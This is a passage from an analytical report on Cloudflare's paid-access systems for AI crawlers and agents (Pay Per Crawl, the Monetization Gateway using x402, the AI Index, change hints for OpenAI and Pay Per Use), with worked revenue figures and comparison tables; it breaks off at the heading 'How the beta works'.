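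Cloudflare's sales also fit Buttle's view, as two media companies switched to it from other suppliers in the hope that AI companies would later pay for their content. The American company that signed the $3.1 million contract also wanted to see which AI companies were taking its content and to protect it. AlphaSense's *Cloudflare Inc Earnings*, a summary of Cloudflare's November call with investors, describes a European company that left a supplier it had used for 17 years, citing Cloudflare's control of bots and its potential to help make money from content.

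That hope may be justified. Prince said in May that media executives were telling him they had signed better deals with AI companies because they could now control access to their content. He gave no figures, and publishers had negotiated these deals themselves, so the deals are evidence more for the value of blocking than for the value of a marketplace.

Buttle did not think the deal was bad for publishers, though. He thought Cloudflare's share of websites was well short of Google's dominance, and that anything that made payment normal would help. But he said the market publishers would be joining "isn't really there at the moment."

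Scott Messer, another publishing consultant, thought Human Native had found a niche among smaller AI developers that want to behave ethically or cannot afford to get around publishers' defences. If so, its customers were not the companies that publishers most want to charge. Payments from a few small developers can make a difference to a film studio between projects, but they are unlikely to make up for the readers a large news site loses to answer engines.

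Tom Bowman, a consultant who used to work at BBC Studios, pointed out that AI developers can often find a willing seller's articles elsewhere, because articles leak from one site to another, sometimes with the publisher's help. He thought charging might work only if all publishers did it. This is a serious objection to selling ordinary web articles, but a much weaker one to selling archives that nobody has put online. Human Native knew most about content that was unlikely to leak, such as these archives, but Cloudflare wanted its help with web articles.

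### What became of the team and the marketplace

Cloudflare did not say in either announcement whether Human Native's marketplace would keep trading. This mattered to rights holders with licences in progress, including the artists who were due a further payment each time a developer trained on their work. A company's contracts normally remain in force when someone buys it, but the rights holders would still need someone to collect the developers' records and pass on the money.

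Smith became a senior director of product in Emerging Tech & Incubation, according to the biography published with Allen and Smith's announcement on Cloudflare's blog. This suggests that Smith's job was to develop new products rather than run the old marketplace as a separate business. As of June 2026, the announcement was Smith's only post on the blog.

By then Cloudflare had cut its workforce by about a fifth. It announced around 1,100 job cuts on 7 May, less than four months after the acquisition, and said it was reorganising around AI. Thomas Seifert, the chief financial officer, told investors that the cuts fell "across all functions and geographies", although they hardly affected salespeople with their own targets. Prince said the company had less need for people who supported those writing code or talking to customers. That description doesn't obviously cover a small team building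 new products, but the results and the executives' prepared remarks don't break the cuts down by team, so we can't tell whether anyone from Human Native lost a job.

Cloudflare kept promoting Act 4 after the cuts. The Investor Day slides included a "Content Marketplace" for selling content automatically and at scale, apparently as a future product. In August, when Cloudflare (2026) published its second-quarter results, Prince said the company was building "payment rails for the Agentic Internet".

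Cloudflare earned its first revenue from Act 4 products in the third quarter, according to AlphaSense, which does not give the amount or say how much went to small sites. MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) reported on 5 November that the company's total revenue for the quarter was $782.5 million. Management described two ways Act 4 might make money. Cloudflare could help AI companies keep up with changing web pages more efficiently, or it could arrange small payments and other compensation when agents use publishers' information. Both are quite different from Human Native's old business of licensing archives for training. Management thought Act 4 could become Cloudflare's largest business within ten years, but could not say when it would start to bring in significant revenue.

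## Charging for each request: Pay Per Crawl and the Monetization Gateway

Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare's system for charging crawlers by the page, entered private beta on 1 July 2025 and was still in it when the company bought Human Native. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a broader system, the Monetization Gateway, which can charge any program for almost any request. Both use HTTP 402, but they differ in who can buy and how the money reaches the seller.

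### How a crawler buys a page

Before a crawler can pay, its operator has to register it with Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes the procedure. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The crawler signs each request with the secret key, and Cloudflare checks the signature against the published key, so an impostor can't add charges to someone else's bill. According to Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, a guide for crawler operators, the operator also connects an account at Stripe, a payments company.

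Web requests and replies carry headers, which are short labelled lines of information sent along with the page. A purchase takes place almost entirely in these headers:

1. The crawler requests a page and identifies itself with three headers. `Signature-Agent` gives the address where its operator publishes the key, `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers and when it expires (after an hour, in Cloudflare's example), and `Signature` contains the signature itself.
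2. Cloudflare holds back the page and replies with HTTP 402 and a `crawler-price` header, such as "USD 0.01".
3. The crawler repeats the request with a `crawler-exact-price` header that matches the price.
4. Cloudflare checks the signature and the offer. If both are in order, it sends the page with HTTP 200, the usual code for success, and a `crawler-charged` header recording the amount.
5. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the operator and pays the site its earnings.

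A crawler can avoid the initial refusal by sending a `crawler-max-price` header with its first request. If the site charges that much or less, Cloudflare delivers the page and charges the site's price, so a crawler that offers ten cents for a one-cent page pays one cent. If the site charges more, the crawler gets a 402. A higher offer doesn't raise the price, although Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (2026) makes Pay Per Crawl sound like an auction by describing a two-sided marketplace where owners set a minimum price and crawlers set a maximum bid.

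Cloudflare bills an operator once a day, by card or bank account, for all its crawlers' purchases, as Allen, Whiteside and colleagues explain in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. Card fees would make it uneconomic to charge for each small purchase separately. Stripe's standard American fee is 2.9% plus 30 cents per transaction, according to stock3's *Why Cloudflare Is Betting on Stablecoins for Agentic Payments*. Collecting $10 as a thousand one-cent payments would cost about $300 in fees, compared with 59 cents for a single $10 charge.

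Operators pay only for pages they receive, but they pay again each time they fetch the same page. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ* advises them to build their own spending limits into their crawlers.

Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) describes improvements made to the system in December 2025. Crawlers must now sign the payment header, so nobody can alter the offered price in transit. Verified crawlers can also download a list of participating sites instead of finding them by requesting pages and being refused.

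### Allow, charge or block

The site's owner chooses one of three settings for each crawler. "Allow" lets it in free, "charge" requires it to pay the site's price, and "block" refuses it with no option to pay. A newspaper might allow a search crawler that brings it readers, charge a crawler that collects training data, and allow another AI company's crawler because it has a separate contract with that company.

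An owner can select "charge" even for a crawler whose operator has no payment account with Cloudflare. Cloudflare then withholds the page, as it would if the owner had blocked the crawler, but includes a price in the refusal. These settings apply only after the site's firewall and bot-blocking rules have run, so an owner who wants to sell to a crawler must first stop blocking it in those rules.

The price is much less flexible. An owner can choose which crawlers to charge, but must charge them all the same price. At launch, that price also applied to every page on a site. Since December 2025, owners have been able to make chosen pages free, such as the homepage. A few files, including robots.txt, are always free. Cloudflare's *Glossary* mentions custom pricing that involves the site's own server, which may allow more variation. However, Godberry Studios, a small company that blogs about the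 system, says separate prices for different sections are not a documented feature.

A site can lose a lot of revenue by charging the same price for every page. Suppose a developer would pay up to 50 cents for each of a magazine's 100 in-depth reports and one cent for each of its 5,000 old news items (invented figures). At one cent a page, the magazine sells everything and earns $51. At 50 cents, it sells only the reports and earns $50. If it charged 50 cents for reports and one cent for news items, it would earn $100.

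The price also doesn't depend on what the buyer does with the page. A developer can pay once for a page, keep the copy and train every later model on it, unless the site's terms or a contract forbid this. Human Native's time-limited and single-model licences let the seller charge again later. Cloudflare's launch post left the question of separate licences for training, search and answering questions to future versions. Allen and colleagues later proposed a payment format that includes a link to the seller's terms, so the buyer could at least see them before paying.

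### What the crawls would earn

In July 2025, Anthropic crawled 38,066 pages for each visitor it sent to a site. At a hypothetical price of $0.001 per page, sites would have earned about $38 per referred visitor if Anthropic had paid for every crawl. OpenAI's crawls would have earned them $1.09 per referred visitor. The table repeats the calculation with October 2026 ratios and with a price of one cent, which Cloudflare uses in its documentation and Godberry Studios gives as the minimum.

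| Earnings from the crawls behind one visit | July 2025, at $0.001 a page | October 2026, at $0.001 a page | October 2026, at $0.01 a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $38.07 | $0.48 | $4.84 |
| OpenAI | $1.09 | $0.78 | $7.82 |
| Perplexity | $0.20 | $4.05 | $40.49 |
| Google | $0.005 | $0.004 | $0.04 |

These figures depend on how many visitors a company sends as well as how many pages it crawls, so they don't measure what a site can earn from crawling. If Anthropic sent twice as many visitors and crawled the same number of pages, its figure would halve, but the site would earn just as much from crawling and have more readers. OpenAI's October figure is too high because Cloudflare lost the ability to count most visits from ChatGPT that month.

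If crawlers paid a tenth of a cent for every attempt, the sample publisher from Cloudflare's investor day would earn $143,000 from its 143 million crawl attempts, and the sample health site would earn about $787,000 from its roughly 787 million. Actual earnings would depend on how many pages each site sold.

Sites are unlikely to collect that much from crawlers that had been fetching pages for free, because a sensible operator that has to pay for every repeat visit will check pages less often and drop sites whose content it can get elsewhere. A low price might lose few of these requests and a high one nearly all of them, but nobody can tell how many a given price will lose until crawlers start paying.

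### Whether crawlers have paid

There is plenty of evidence that sites ask crawlers for payment, but very little that they get it. Allen and colleagues reported that sites on Cloudflare sent bots and crawlers more than a billion 402 responses a day. Those responses were refusals, since a crawler that pays gets a 200. Many may not have included a price. Cloudflare announced in *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* that all its paying customers could send customised 402 messages, whether or not they used Pay Per Crawl.

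Something Inc., a web agency, lists Condé Nast, Time, the Associated Press, Reddit and Pinterest among the users of AI Crawl Control, the Cloudflare toolset that includes Pay Per Crawl. It adds that nobody has published what the 402 responses are worth in dollars to a mid-sized publisher. According to Cloudflare's accounts, its first Act 4 revenue came more than a year after Pay Per Crawl began, which suggests that either crawlers had paid very little by then or Cloudflare had passed on everything they paid. A year after launch, Cloudflare was still asking publishers and AI companies to apply for the private beta.

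Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, gave the fullest account from a seller when it discussed Pay Per Crawl on its podcast. It already licensed its archive to leading AI laboratories, under contracts that covered most of its data, but it also saw heavy traffic from bots whose operators had never asked for a licence. Some of these bots came from companies that were not competing to develop AI and seemed to have other uses for the data. Janice Manningham, who leads product strategy at Stack Overflow, wanted to find out whether some of the operators would buy a smaller amount of data without a long negotiation.

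When Stack Overflow replaced its usual refusals with 402s, some of the bots stopped coming. "It's almost like they got the message," said Josh Zhang, one of its engineers. This saved the site the cost of handling their requests, but suggests that their operators did not want to pay that price, or to pay at all. Manningham said she hoped the people behind the bots would add payment details, but nobody on the podcast mentioned a completed sale.

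Will Allen of Cloudflare, who joined the discussion, said a 402 response could lead to a licence without any automatic payment, because someone at an AI company might notice the refusals in its logs and call the site to arrange one. He said other customers combined some automatic payments with direct deals, but gave no names or amounts. Large sites with sales teams can take advantage of such a call, but small sites often can't, so they need automatic payment most.

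Meanwhile, publishers have been paying Cloudflare. The American media company's three-year, $3.1 million contract was for AI Crawl Control, and the company expected AI companies to pay for its content "eventually". To recover the contract's cost of about $1 million a year through Pay Per Crawl, it would have to sell about a billion pages a year at a tenth of a cent each, or 100 million at one cent. Recovering the full cost is a demanding test, since the company gets other things for its money, but the figures give a sense of how much crawling automatic payments would need.

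### Payment without an account

Pay Per Crawl works only with crawler operators that have registered with Cloudflare, whereas the Monetization Gateway is meant to let a seller charge a program it has never dealt with. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper announced the gateway on 1 July 2026 in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, and a closed beta began on 30 September. The gateway covers web pages, datasets, APIs (services that programs use to request data or work from one another) and tools that AI models call through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to software.

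An agent may need one search from one service and one file conversion from another. Normally its user would have to open an account, enter a card number and obtain an access key for each service. The gateway uses x402, a protocol designed by the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Cloudflare's `crawler-price` headers work only with Pay Per Crawl, but any seller can use x402's format, and any program that supports it can pay. In June 2026 Amazon Web Services added x402 to its own content delivery network, according to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site.

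The beta accepts USDC, a stablecoin, or digital token designed to keep a steady value. Its issuer, Circle, aims to keep each token worth one dollar. Transfers take place on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, a shared ledger of who holds what. VAR/LOG/CZ's *Cloudflare Monetization Gateway* (2026), an article on a Czech web developer's blog, follows a payment through the system.

The agent sends an ordinary request, and Cloudflare replies with a 402. The reply's `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` header gives the price, the currency and the wallet address where the seller receives tokens. The agent signs an authorisation for the payment and repeats the request with the signed authorisation in a `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` header. Cloudflare checks that the authorisation is valid before forwarding the request to the seller's server. Once the server has produced its answer, a Coinbase service called a facilitator transfers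 the tokens on Base, and the agent receives the answer. The tokens go straight from the buyer's wallet to the seller's, and the seller can spend them or exchange them for dollars in a bank account.

Lohe and colleagues say such payments can settle in under a second for a fraction of a cent. They also count the absence of chargebacks, in which a card company reverses a payment after a complaint, as an advantage. That helps the seller, but a buyer whose agent pays for a useless file has no card company to complain to and may not know who the seller is.

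Cloudflare had recognised the difficulty earlier, when Allen and colleagues wrote that agents and crawlers often need a delay before settlement to leave time for disputes. They proposed a "deferred" form of x402, in which the buyer would sign a promise to pay and get the content at once, and the seller would collect the money later, perhaps as one daily charge to a card. They planned to bring this to Pay Per Crawl. Cloudflare's developer documentation describes a competing protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, that already accepts cards as well as stablecoins and lets buyers pay x402 sellers.

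Stack Overflow's *Beyond block or allow* (2026) predicts that x402 will extend paid access to anonymous bots, since the seller no longer needs to know who is making the request. This should help sellers charge agents whose users are willing to pay for a single page but would never open an account to get it. However, a scraper that already gets pages free by posing as a human visitor has no new reason to pay.

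### Prices and settlement compared

Sellers have far more control over prices in the gateway than in Pay Per Crawl. They write rules that set a price for particular addresses on their site, and can narrow a rule by the visitor's country, software or other details of the request. They can also charge only verified bots and let people in free. Each request can cost between $0.001 and $100. Matthew Prince has suggested that sites may charge less to agents that explain why they are visiting (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*).

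The price can also depend on how much work a request takes. The agent authorises a maximum amount, and the seller's server does the work and then reports how much to charge. Lohe and colleagues give the example of an image generator that charges up to $2, depending on how much computing it uses. The buyer has to trust the amount the seller reports, though it can't exceed the maximum. Under Human Native's video licence, the sellers had to trust the buyer's records.

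| | Pay Per Crawl | Monetization Gateway (beta) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A crawler registered with Cloudflare | An eligible US buyer's program, with USDC to spend |
| Seller | A site that Cloudflare has admitted to the private beta | An eligible US customer of Cloudflare |
| What the buyer gets | One fetch of a web page | One request for a page, dataset, API or tool |
| Price | One price for the site, with some pages free | Set by the seller's rules, from $0.001 to $100 |
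| Who counts the sales | Cloudflare | Cloudflare, with the seller reporting usage when the price varies |
| Settlement | Cloudflare bills the operator daily and pays the site | USDC goes from the buyer's wallet to the seller's |
| If the buyer does not pay | HTTP 402 and no page | HTTP 402 and no access |

Cloudflare had not announced its own fee for the gateway by mid-October, according to VAR/LOG/CZ. At the lowest prices, a fee of even a tenth of a cent per request would take everything the seller earned.

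### The first sellers

To join the beta, sellers must be in the United States and have had a Cloudflare account for more than 60 days, with a payment card on file. Their site must also have run through Cloudflare's network for at least 30 days. Rohin Lohe, the product manager, said the company planned to make the gateway widely available by early 2027 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*). In August, Cloudflare also introduced cloudflare.pay for buyers, which lets an agent prove that it acts for a user and spend from a linked wallet.

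Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names three sellers. Cloudflare's own AI Gateway now lets developers pay for each request they send through it to AI models. Ceramic.ai sells searches of an index of more than 40 billion web pages at a fixed price, without requiring an account key. Stocktwits, a social network for investors, sells data on the mood and trends around particular shares.

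VAR/LOG/CZ calls a fourth seller, API2PDF, the most revealing. It converts web pages and documents into PDF files, and used to require new customers to register, then enter a card after a free first month. By Cloudflare's account, more than half of those interested dropped out as a result. A program without an account can now pay for a single conversion. This is a plausible use for x402, but the lost customers are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because some of them probably didn't want to pay once the free month ended, and an easier way to pay would not have kept them.

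Each of these sellers provides something the buyer needs afresh every time, such as a new search or another converted file, so a charge for each request follows the buyer's use fairly closely. This is not true of a newspaper article, which an AI company can fetch once and use in thousands of answers. Lohe and colleagues put web pages first in their list of what the gateway could charge for, but by the time the beta opened, Cloudflare was recommending the gateway mainly for APIs, tools and data. It directs owners of content that a company fetches once and uses many times to a separate system, Pay Per Use. Cloudflare began to develop that system because, as its *Making AI search smarter* puts it, crawling is "a crude measure of value".

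## Selling notice of changes: the AI Index and the work with OpenAI

Another drawback of charging for each crawl is that many crawls find nothing new. Crawlers usually check whether a page has changed by fetching it again. Cloudflare has worked on two ways of telling AI developers about changes instead. The first, the AI Index, would let site owners sell their content together with updates to it. Allen and Smith described this product most fully when they announced the purchase of Human Native. Under a later arrangement, OpenAI pays for hints from Cloudflare about which pages have changed.

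### How the AI Index is meant to work

Cloudflare's *An AI Index for all our customers* (2025) announced a private beta on 26 September 2025, nearly four months before the acquisition. The design is called publish and subscribe, or pub/sub. A sender posts each message once to a go-between, which passes it on to everyone who has asked for messages of that kind. In the AI Index the website is the sender, Cloudflare is the go-between and the AI developers are the subscribers:

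1. The site's owner switches the index on. Cloudflare divides the pages into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software search by meaning as well as by exact words.
2. A developer finds the site in a directory and looks at measures of its content, such as how unusual, detailed and popular it is, before deciding whether to subscribe.
3. The owner publishes or edits a page, and Cloudflare updates the index straight away.
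4. Cloudflare sends every subscriber an update in a structured format, which software can read without having to pick the article out from the menus and advertisements around it.
5. The developer pays for access through Pay Per Crawl or x402.

Cloudflare gave inconsistent descriptions of what an update contains. In one place it promised subscribers "content updates" that would keep them current without crawling again. In another it said subscribers would learn from the messages when to "retrieve or crawl for new content". A developer that receives only a notice, rather than the new text, still has to fetch the page and may have to pay for it. It is also unclear whether updates under the OpenAI arrangement contain the new text or only a notice.

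The index would also let developers search a site directly or download its content in bulk. Agents could connect to it through MCP, the standard that the Monetization Gateway also supports. The site's owner could leave the index altogether, or choose which pages to include and who could use them. A magazine, for example, could offer its product reviews and keep its investigations out.

Cloudflare planned an Open Index so that a developer who wanted thousands of sites would not have to subscribe to each one. It would combine the participating sites and offer bundles on subjects such as news or scientific research. Developers would still pay the site that supplied each result. This resembles Human Native's plan to pool small publishers' archives, except that the Open Index's contents would keep changing.

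### What a developer gains over its own crawl

Allen and Smith argue for the index because crawling leaves developers with duplicates, spam and messy data that is expensive to process. The saving on processing is their most convincing point. If fifty developers want the same site, each must now extract the text from its pages. Cloudflare could do much of that work once, as Human Native's staff did when they prepared an archive for sale.

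Duplicates may be a smaller problem than Allen and Smith suggest. Cloudflare's research with ETH Zurich found that more than 90% of the pages that large crawlers process are unique by content, according to PPC Land (2026). The research may count two copies of a news agency story as different if they have different page layouts, so developers could still have many near-copies to remove. But the AI Index wouldn't necessarily remove them, since two newspapers that print the same story could both join.

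Asking owners to opt in does not keep spam out, because spammers want AI systems to find their pages and would want this even more if developers paid for each visit. The Open Index was to have filters for quality, originality and depth, and its value to developers would depend on how well those filters worked. Paying for each update would also give honest owners a reason to make trivial edits, so subscribers would need to know how much a page had changed before paying for it again.

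Even a good index would cover only the Cloudflare customers that joined it. Developers would still need crawlers for everything else, so they could save only part of the cost of running them.

Cloudflare described most of these features in the future tense. In July 2026, ten months after the announcement, it was still inviting site owners and developers to apply for the private beta on its sign-up page, *An AI index for content creators and AI builders*. There has been no sign of a general release since then.

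### Crawls that find nothing new

On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the crawl traffic from "good bots" goes to pages that have not changed since the bots' last visit. It defines good bots as those that are open about their identity and purpose, respect site owners' choices and act in good faith, so the figure excludes scrapers that disguise themselves.

Cloudflare wrote only that its data "suggests" this, and did not explain how it decided that a page had changed. A news page may show a new advertisement or list of popular stories every time it loads, while the article stays the same. If Cloudflare counted those pages as changed, the true share of useless fetches is higher.

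The table illustrates the possible saving by comparing a system that sends a notice of every change with two ways of crawling an imaginary site. The site has 10,000 pages, of which 200, chosen at random, change each day.

| | Pages fetched each day | Fetches that find a change | Average delay in finding a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl the whole site daily | 10,000 | 200 | 12 hours |
| Crawl a tenth of the site daily | 1,000 | About 180 | 5 days |
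| Fetch pages only on notice | 200 | 200 | As long as the notice takes |

The daily crawl wastes 98% of its fetches. The slower crawl makes a tenth as many requests, but the developer's copy of a changed page is out of date for five days on average. Unlike either crawl, notices give the developer fresh pages with few requests to the site.

Real crawlers probably waste fewer fetches than the daily crawl in the table, because they can learn that a homepage changes every hour and an old article almost never does. If half of a crawler's fetches found a change, it would need 400 fetches to find all 200 changes on this site, and notices would save 200 fetches a day instead of 9,800. Cloudflare's figure implies roughly this proportion. Halving the traffic from well-behaved crawlers would still be a useful saving for sites that pay to serve them.

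Notices could, however, reduce what site owners earn from Pay Per Crawl. At a tenth of a cent per page, a developer that crawled the whole site daily would owe its owner $10 a day, or $3,650 a year. A developer that fetched only the 200 changed pages would owe 20 cents a day, or $73 a year. The owner would have to charge five cents a page to earn $3,650 a year from those pages. The owner was never likely to collect that much, because no sensible developer would pay to fetch 9,800 unchanged pages every day. But owners would still need to account for the lost charges when setting their prices.

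### The research programme

Cloudflare published the figure to launch a research programme on change signals. The programme combines Cloudflare's data on human and automated traffic with information that customers choose to share about how fresh their pages are. It is meant to measure whether answer engines find newer and better pages with these signals, and how much crawling the signals prevent. Cloudflare said it would publish the results and make the service widely available later in 2026, though PPC Land noted that the company gave no date.

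Cloudflare limited the programme to search and ruled out sharing content with the AI companies or using anything in the programme to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The AI Index, by contrast, was meant to deliver content and to serve training as well as search.

Limiting the programme to search protects owners who want to appear in answers without supplying training data, but it leaves out most crawling. Training and mixed-purpose crawlers made about 88% of crawler requests in June 2026, according to Weiss and colleagues. Nobody has published how many of the useless fetches come from each kind of crawler, so the programme could prevent many of those made by search crawlers and still make little difference to a site's total.

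Cloudflare can supply hints for OpenAI's search crawler alone. But when a company uses the same crawler for search and training, a hint that sends it to a new page for search could also help the company collect training data.

The plan was also to show participating sites what people were asking and how the sites' pages appeared in AI results. Publishers could use this information to decide what to write or which pages to improve, but it would not itself provide income.

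### From a pilot to a paid service

Cloudflare named OpenAI as a partner a week later. In its press release of 8 July, Cloudflare (2026) described a pilot that would use information from "participating websites" about the freshness of their content, the quality of their traffic and actual changes to their pages. Nick Ryder, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said the company wanted to see whether this information could help it find content more efficiently.

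PPC Land pointed out that the companies did not name the participating sites, describe how an owner could join or set a measure of success. They also did not repeat the promises about content and training that Cloudflare had made a week earlier. Those promises may well apply to the pilot, which was about search, but an owner deciding whether to take part would want to see them in writing.

The Next Web's *Cloudflare spent a year blocking AI crawlers* called the pilot a notable turn, since Cloudflare had been helping sites withhold this kind of content and was now helping an AI company reach it. The two services are compatible if site owners can choose between them, since some want ChatGPT to find their pages and others want to keep it out until OpenAI pays. The missing details about joining matter because the pilot would be harder to defend if Cloudflare sent hints about sites whose owners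 had not agreed.

Cloudflare (2026) described the work on 15 October in *Cloudflare and OpenAI: making AI discovery better for everyone*. The company wanted AI services to discover worthwhile pages, stay current as those pages changed and crawl less often for nothing, and it expected users and site owners alike to benefit. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot* that Cloudflare said its signals had helped OpenAI add hundreds of millions of new pages to the index behind ChatGPT's search.

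That is a large number, but it doesn't measure the waste that Cloudflare had complained about in July. Adding new pages requires more fetching, at least at first, and OpenAI might have found many of these pages later without help. To know how much the signals contributed, we would need to compare these sites with similar ones for which OpenAI received no signals.

It is also hard to tell whether the new pages brought their owners any visitors. OpenAI's crawl-to-referral ratio cannot show this, because Cloudflare could not count most visits from ChatGPT that month. Even once that is fixed, the ratio will be a poor guide, because it will improve if OpenAI stops fetching unchanged pages, whether or not more people visit the sites.

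### Who gets OpenAI's money

In November, Prince said that OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages change, Southern reported. This is among the clearest evidence that a leading AI developer will pay for something Cloudflare has built in this line of business. How much site owners benefit depends largely on who gets the money.

Any money OpenAI pays for the hints probably goes to Cloudflare, which supplies them. The July announcement mentioned no payment to publishers, and no evidence has emerged since then that sites get a share. When Cloudflare plans to pay its customers, it usually makes that the main point of the announcement. *Pay Per Use* (2026), for example, introduced a system for paying owners when AI companies report using their content. The timing also fits, because the pilot began in the quarter when Cloudflare earned its first Act 4 revenue. That revenue may include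 OpenAI's payments, but this is only an inference.

The table sets the arrangement beside the AI Index. The entries for OpenAI are partly inferred from how the hints work.

| | AI Index, as planned | Hints for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer buys | A site's content, with updates | Notice that a page has changed |
| Who sets the price | The site's owner | Probably Cloudflare and OpenAI |
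| Who counts the sales | Cloudflare | Probably Cloudflare |
| Who receives the money | The site's owner | Probably Cloudflare |
| If the developer does not pay | No access to the index, but it can still crawl pages the site leaves open | No hints, but it can still crawl pages the site leaves open |

A payment for a hint does not cover the content. After receiving a hint, OpenAI's crawler still has to fetch the page, and if the site lets it in free, the owner receives nothing for the text. A payment for a hint also doesn't depend on how often, if ever, ChatGPT uses the page in its answers.

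There is still a reasonable case for giving site owners a share. A hint is worth buying only because somebody has written something new, and Cloudflare's July programme relied partly on information that its customers had chosen to provide. On the other hand, Cloudflare detects and reports the changes, and owners get fewer useless requests and a better chance of appearing in ChatGPT's answers. Whether those benefits are fair compensation depends on the site. A shop may gain customers if its new prices reach ChatGPT within minutes, but a newspaper could lose readers if a hint helps ChatGPT summarise an exclusive story in its first few hours, when the story is worth most.

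## Paying when content appears in an answer: Pay Per Use

With Pay Per Use, Cloudflare is trying to tie payments to how often an AI company uses a page in its answers. The scheme pays content owners when an AI company reports using their content. OpenAI's payments for hints and the charges under Pay Per Crawl do not depend on such use. Cloudflare announced two Pay Per Use experiments on 1 July 2026 and a beta on 30 September.

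### What two pages would earn

Cloudflare argued in July that crawling is a poor guide to value, because an answer engine might cite one page in thousands of answers after a single crawl and never use another page that crawlers fetch repeatedly. The table illustrates this argument with prices. The charge of $0.001 per crawl is the lowest price in a guide from Prebid, an advertising-technology group, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026). The charge of $0.002 per use is invented.

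| | Crawls | Uses in answers | Earnings at $0.001 a crawl | Earnings at $0.002 a use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 1 | 5,000 | $0.001 | $10.00 |
| Page B | 500 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.00 |

When crawlers pay per fetch, the page that nobody used earns 500 times as much as the page used in 5,000 answers. Few developers would pay $10 for the single crawl of page A, because they haven't read it and neither they nor its owner knows beforehand how many answers it will serve. Paying for each use removes the need to estimate that number.

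The owner takes on more risk in return. Page B's site responds to 500 requests at its own expense and earns nothing. A site could offset that cost by also charging a small fee for each crawl, but Cloudflare describes Pay Per Crawl as becoming Pay Per Use, not running alongside it.

Counting uses is also crude, because at a flat rate an investigation that took a journalist six months earns the same per answer as a page of opening hours. Still, people in the industry had wanted something like this. Anthony Katsur of IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, was already arguing for payment per query when Pay Per Crawl launched, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare launches pay per crawl to monetize AI content access*.

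### Ceramic.ai pays for search results

Ceramic.ai, which also sells searches through the Monetization Gateway, is a search engine for AI models and agents. A model or agent sends it keywords, Ceramic returns matching pages from its index, and the customer's model reads them and writes an answer. Publishers who opt in earn money when their content appears in Ceramic's results.

A page can therefore earn money without contributing to any answer. Cloudflare expects an agent to search dozens of times to answer a single question. Suppose it makes 20 searches, a magazine's article appears in eight of them, and the model doesn't use the article in its answer. Anna Patterson, Ceramic's founder, promised payment "every single time" content appears, so the magazine should be paid eight times. The Next Web (2026) reported that Cloudflare now pays publishers when their content shapes an AI answer, but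 Ceramic's offer is to pay whenever content appears in search results. Ceramic's rule is probably more practical, since the company knows which pages it returned but may be unable to see how a customer's model used them.

PPC Land noted that neither Ceramic nor You.com, the other company in the July experiments, had disclosed any pricing. Ceramic's prices for its own customers give some idea of what it can afford. In its *FAQs*, Ceramic gives a starting price of $0.05 for 1,000 searches and says that competing services generally charge between $0.30 and $10 or more. The table assumes that a search company passes half its price on to content owners and divides the money equally among ten results, but both assumptions are invented.

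| Price of 1,000 searches | Payment per appearance | Earnings from 5,000 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 (Ceramic's starting price) | $0.0000025 | 1.25 cents |
| $1 (the lowest price the Monetization Gateway allows) | $0.00005 | 25 cents |
| $10 (an expensive competitor) | $0.0005 | $2.50 |

On these assumptions, page A would earn about a cent from Ceramic's cheapest searches instead of $10. That is more than the tenth of a cent it earned from its one crawl, but a site would need 400 million appearances to make $1,000. To pay $0.002 for each appearance, the search company would have to charge four cents a search, 800 times Ceramic's starting price. Lohe and colleagues mentioned a few cents per web search as an example of pricing by use, so Cloudflare may expect searches to become much more expensive than Ceramic's are now. Payments could also be higher at first if only one or two of the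 ten results come from sites that have joined.

Owners get information as well as money. Ceramic reports the top queries that lead to a site's content, the page and snippet (the extract shown in the results), and the average ranking position. A gardening site might find that its article on tomato blight usually ranks seventh for a common question, and rewrite the article to answer that question earlier. Given the payments in the table, this information could easily be worth more to the site than the money.

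Some owners will use the same information to write pages just to collect payments. Ceramic may be especially exposed to this because its search is lexical: it matches the words in a query, along with synonyms and variants, against the words on a page. An owner who knows the top queries therefore knows which words to repeat. Ceramic would need to rank such pages low or refuse to pay for them, much as ordinary search engines have to deal with keyword-stuffed pages.

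### You.com buys single items

You.com, another AI search company, is trying a system that lets its agents pay for individual pieces of premium content when they need them, with no upfront commitment. For example, an agent researching a shipping company's debts could buy one article from a trade journal that its user would never subscribe to.

This should suit specialised publishers better than Ceramic's arrangement does. The agent chooses an article because a task requires it, so the price can reflect what the article is worth to the buyer and isn't limited to part of a fraction of a cent per search. However, existing subscribers may switch to buying single articles. If the journal charges $1,000 a year and sells articles to agents for $5 (invented prices), it has to sell 200 articles to replace the revenue from each subscriber it loses.

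Cloudflare did not explain in July who sets You.com's prices, or whether You.com must pay again when a second user needs the same article. If You.com can keep and reuse the article, one purchase could serve thousands of answers, which is the problem Cloudflare identified with charging for crawls.

| | Ceramic.ai | You.com |
|---|---|---|
| What the company pays for | An appearance in its search results | A particular piece of premium content |
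| Who sets the price | Ceramic brings its own payment model; rate undisclosed in July | Undisclosed in July |
| Who counts the sales | Ceramic | Undisclosed in July, but the seller could count deliveries from its own site |
| If the company does not pay | The owner can leave the scheme and block its crawler, but Ceramic may already have a copy | The seller can withhold the item |

### How the beta works

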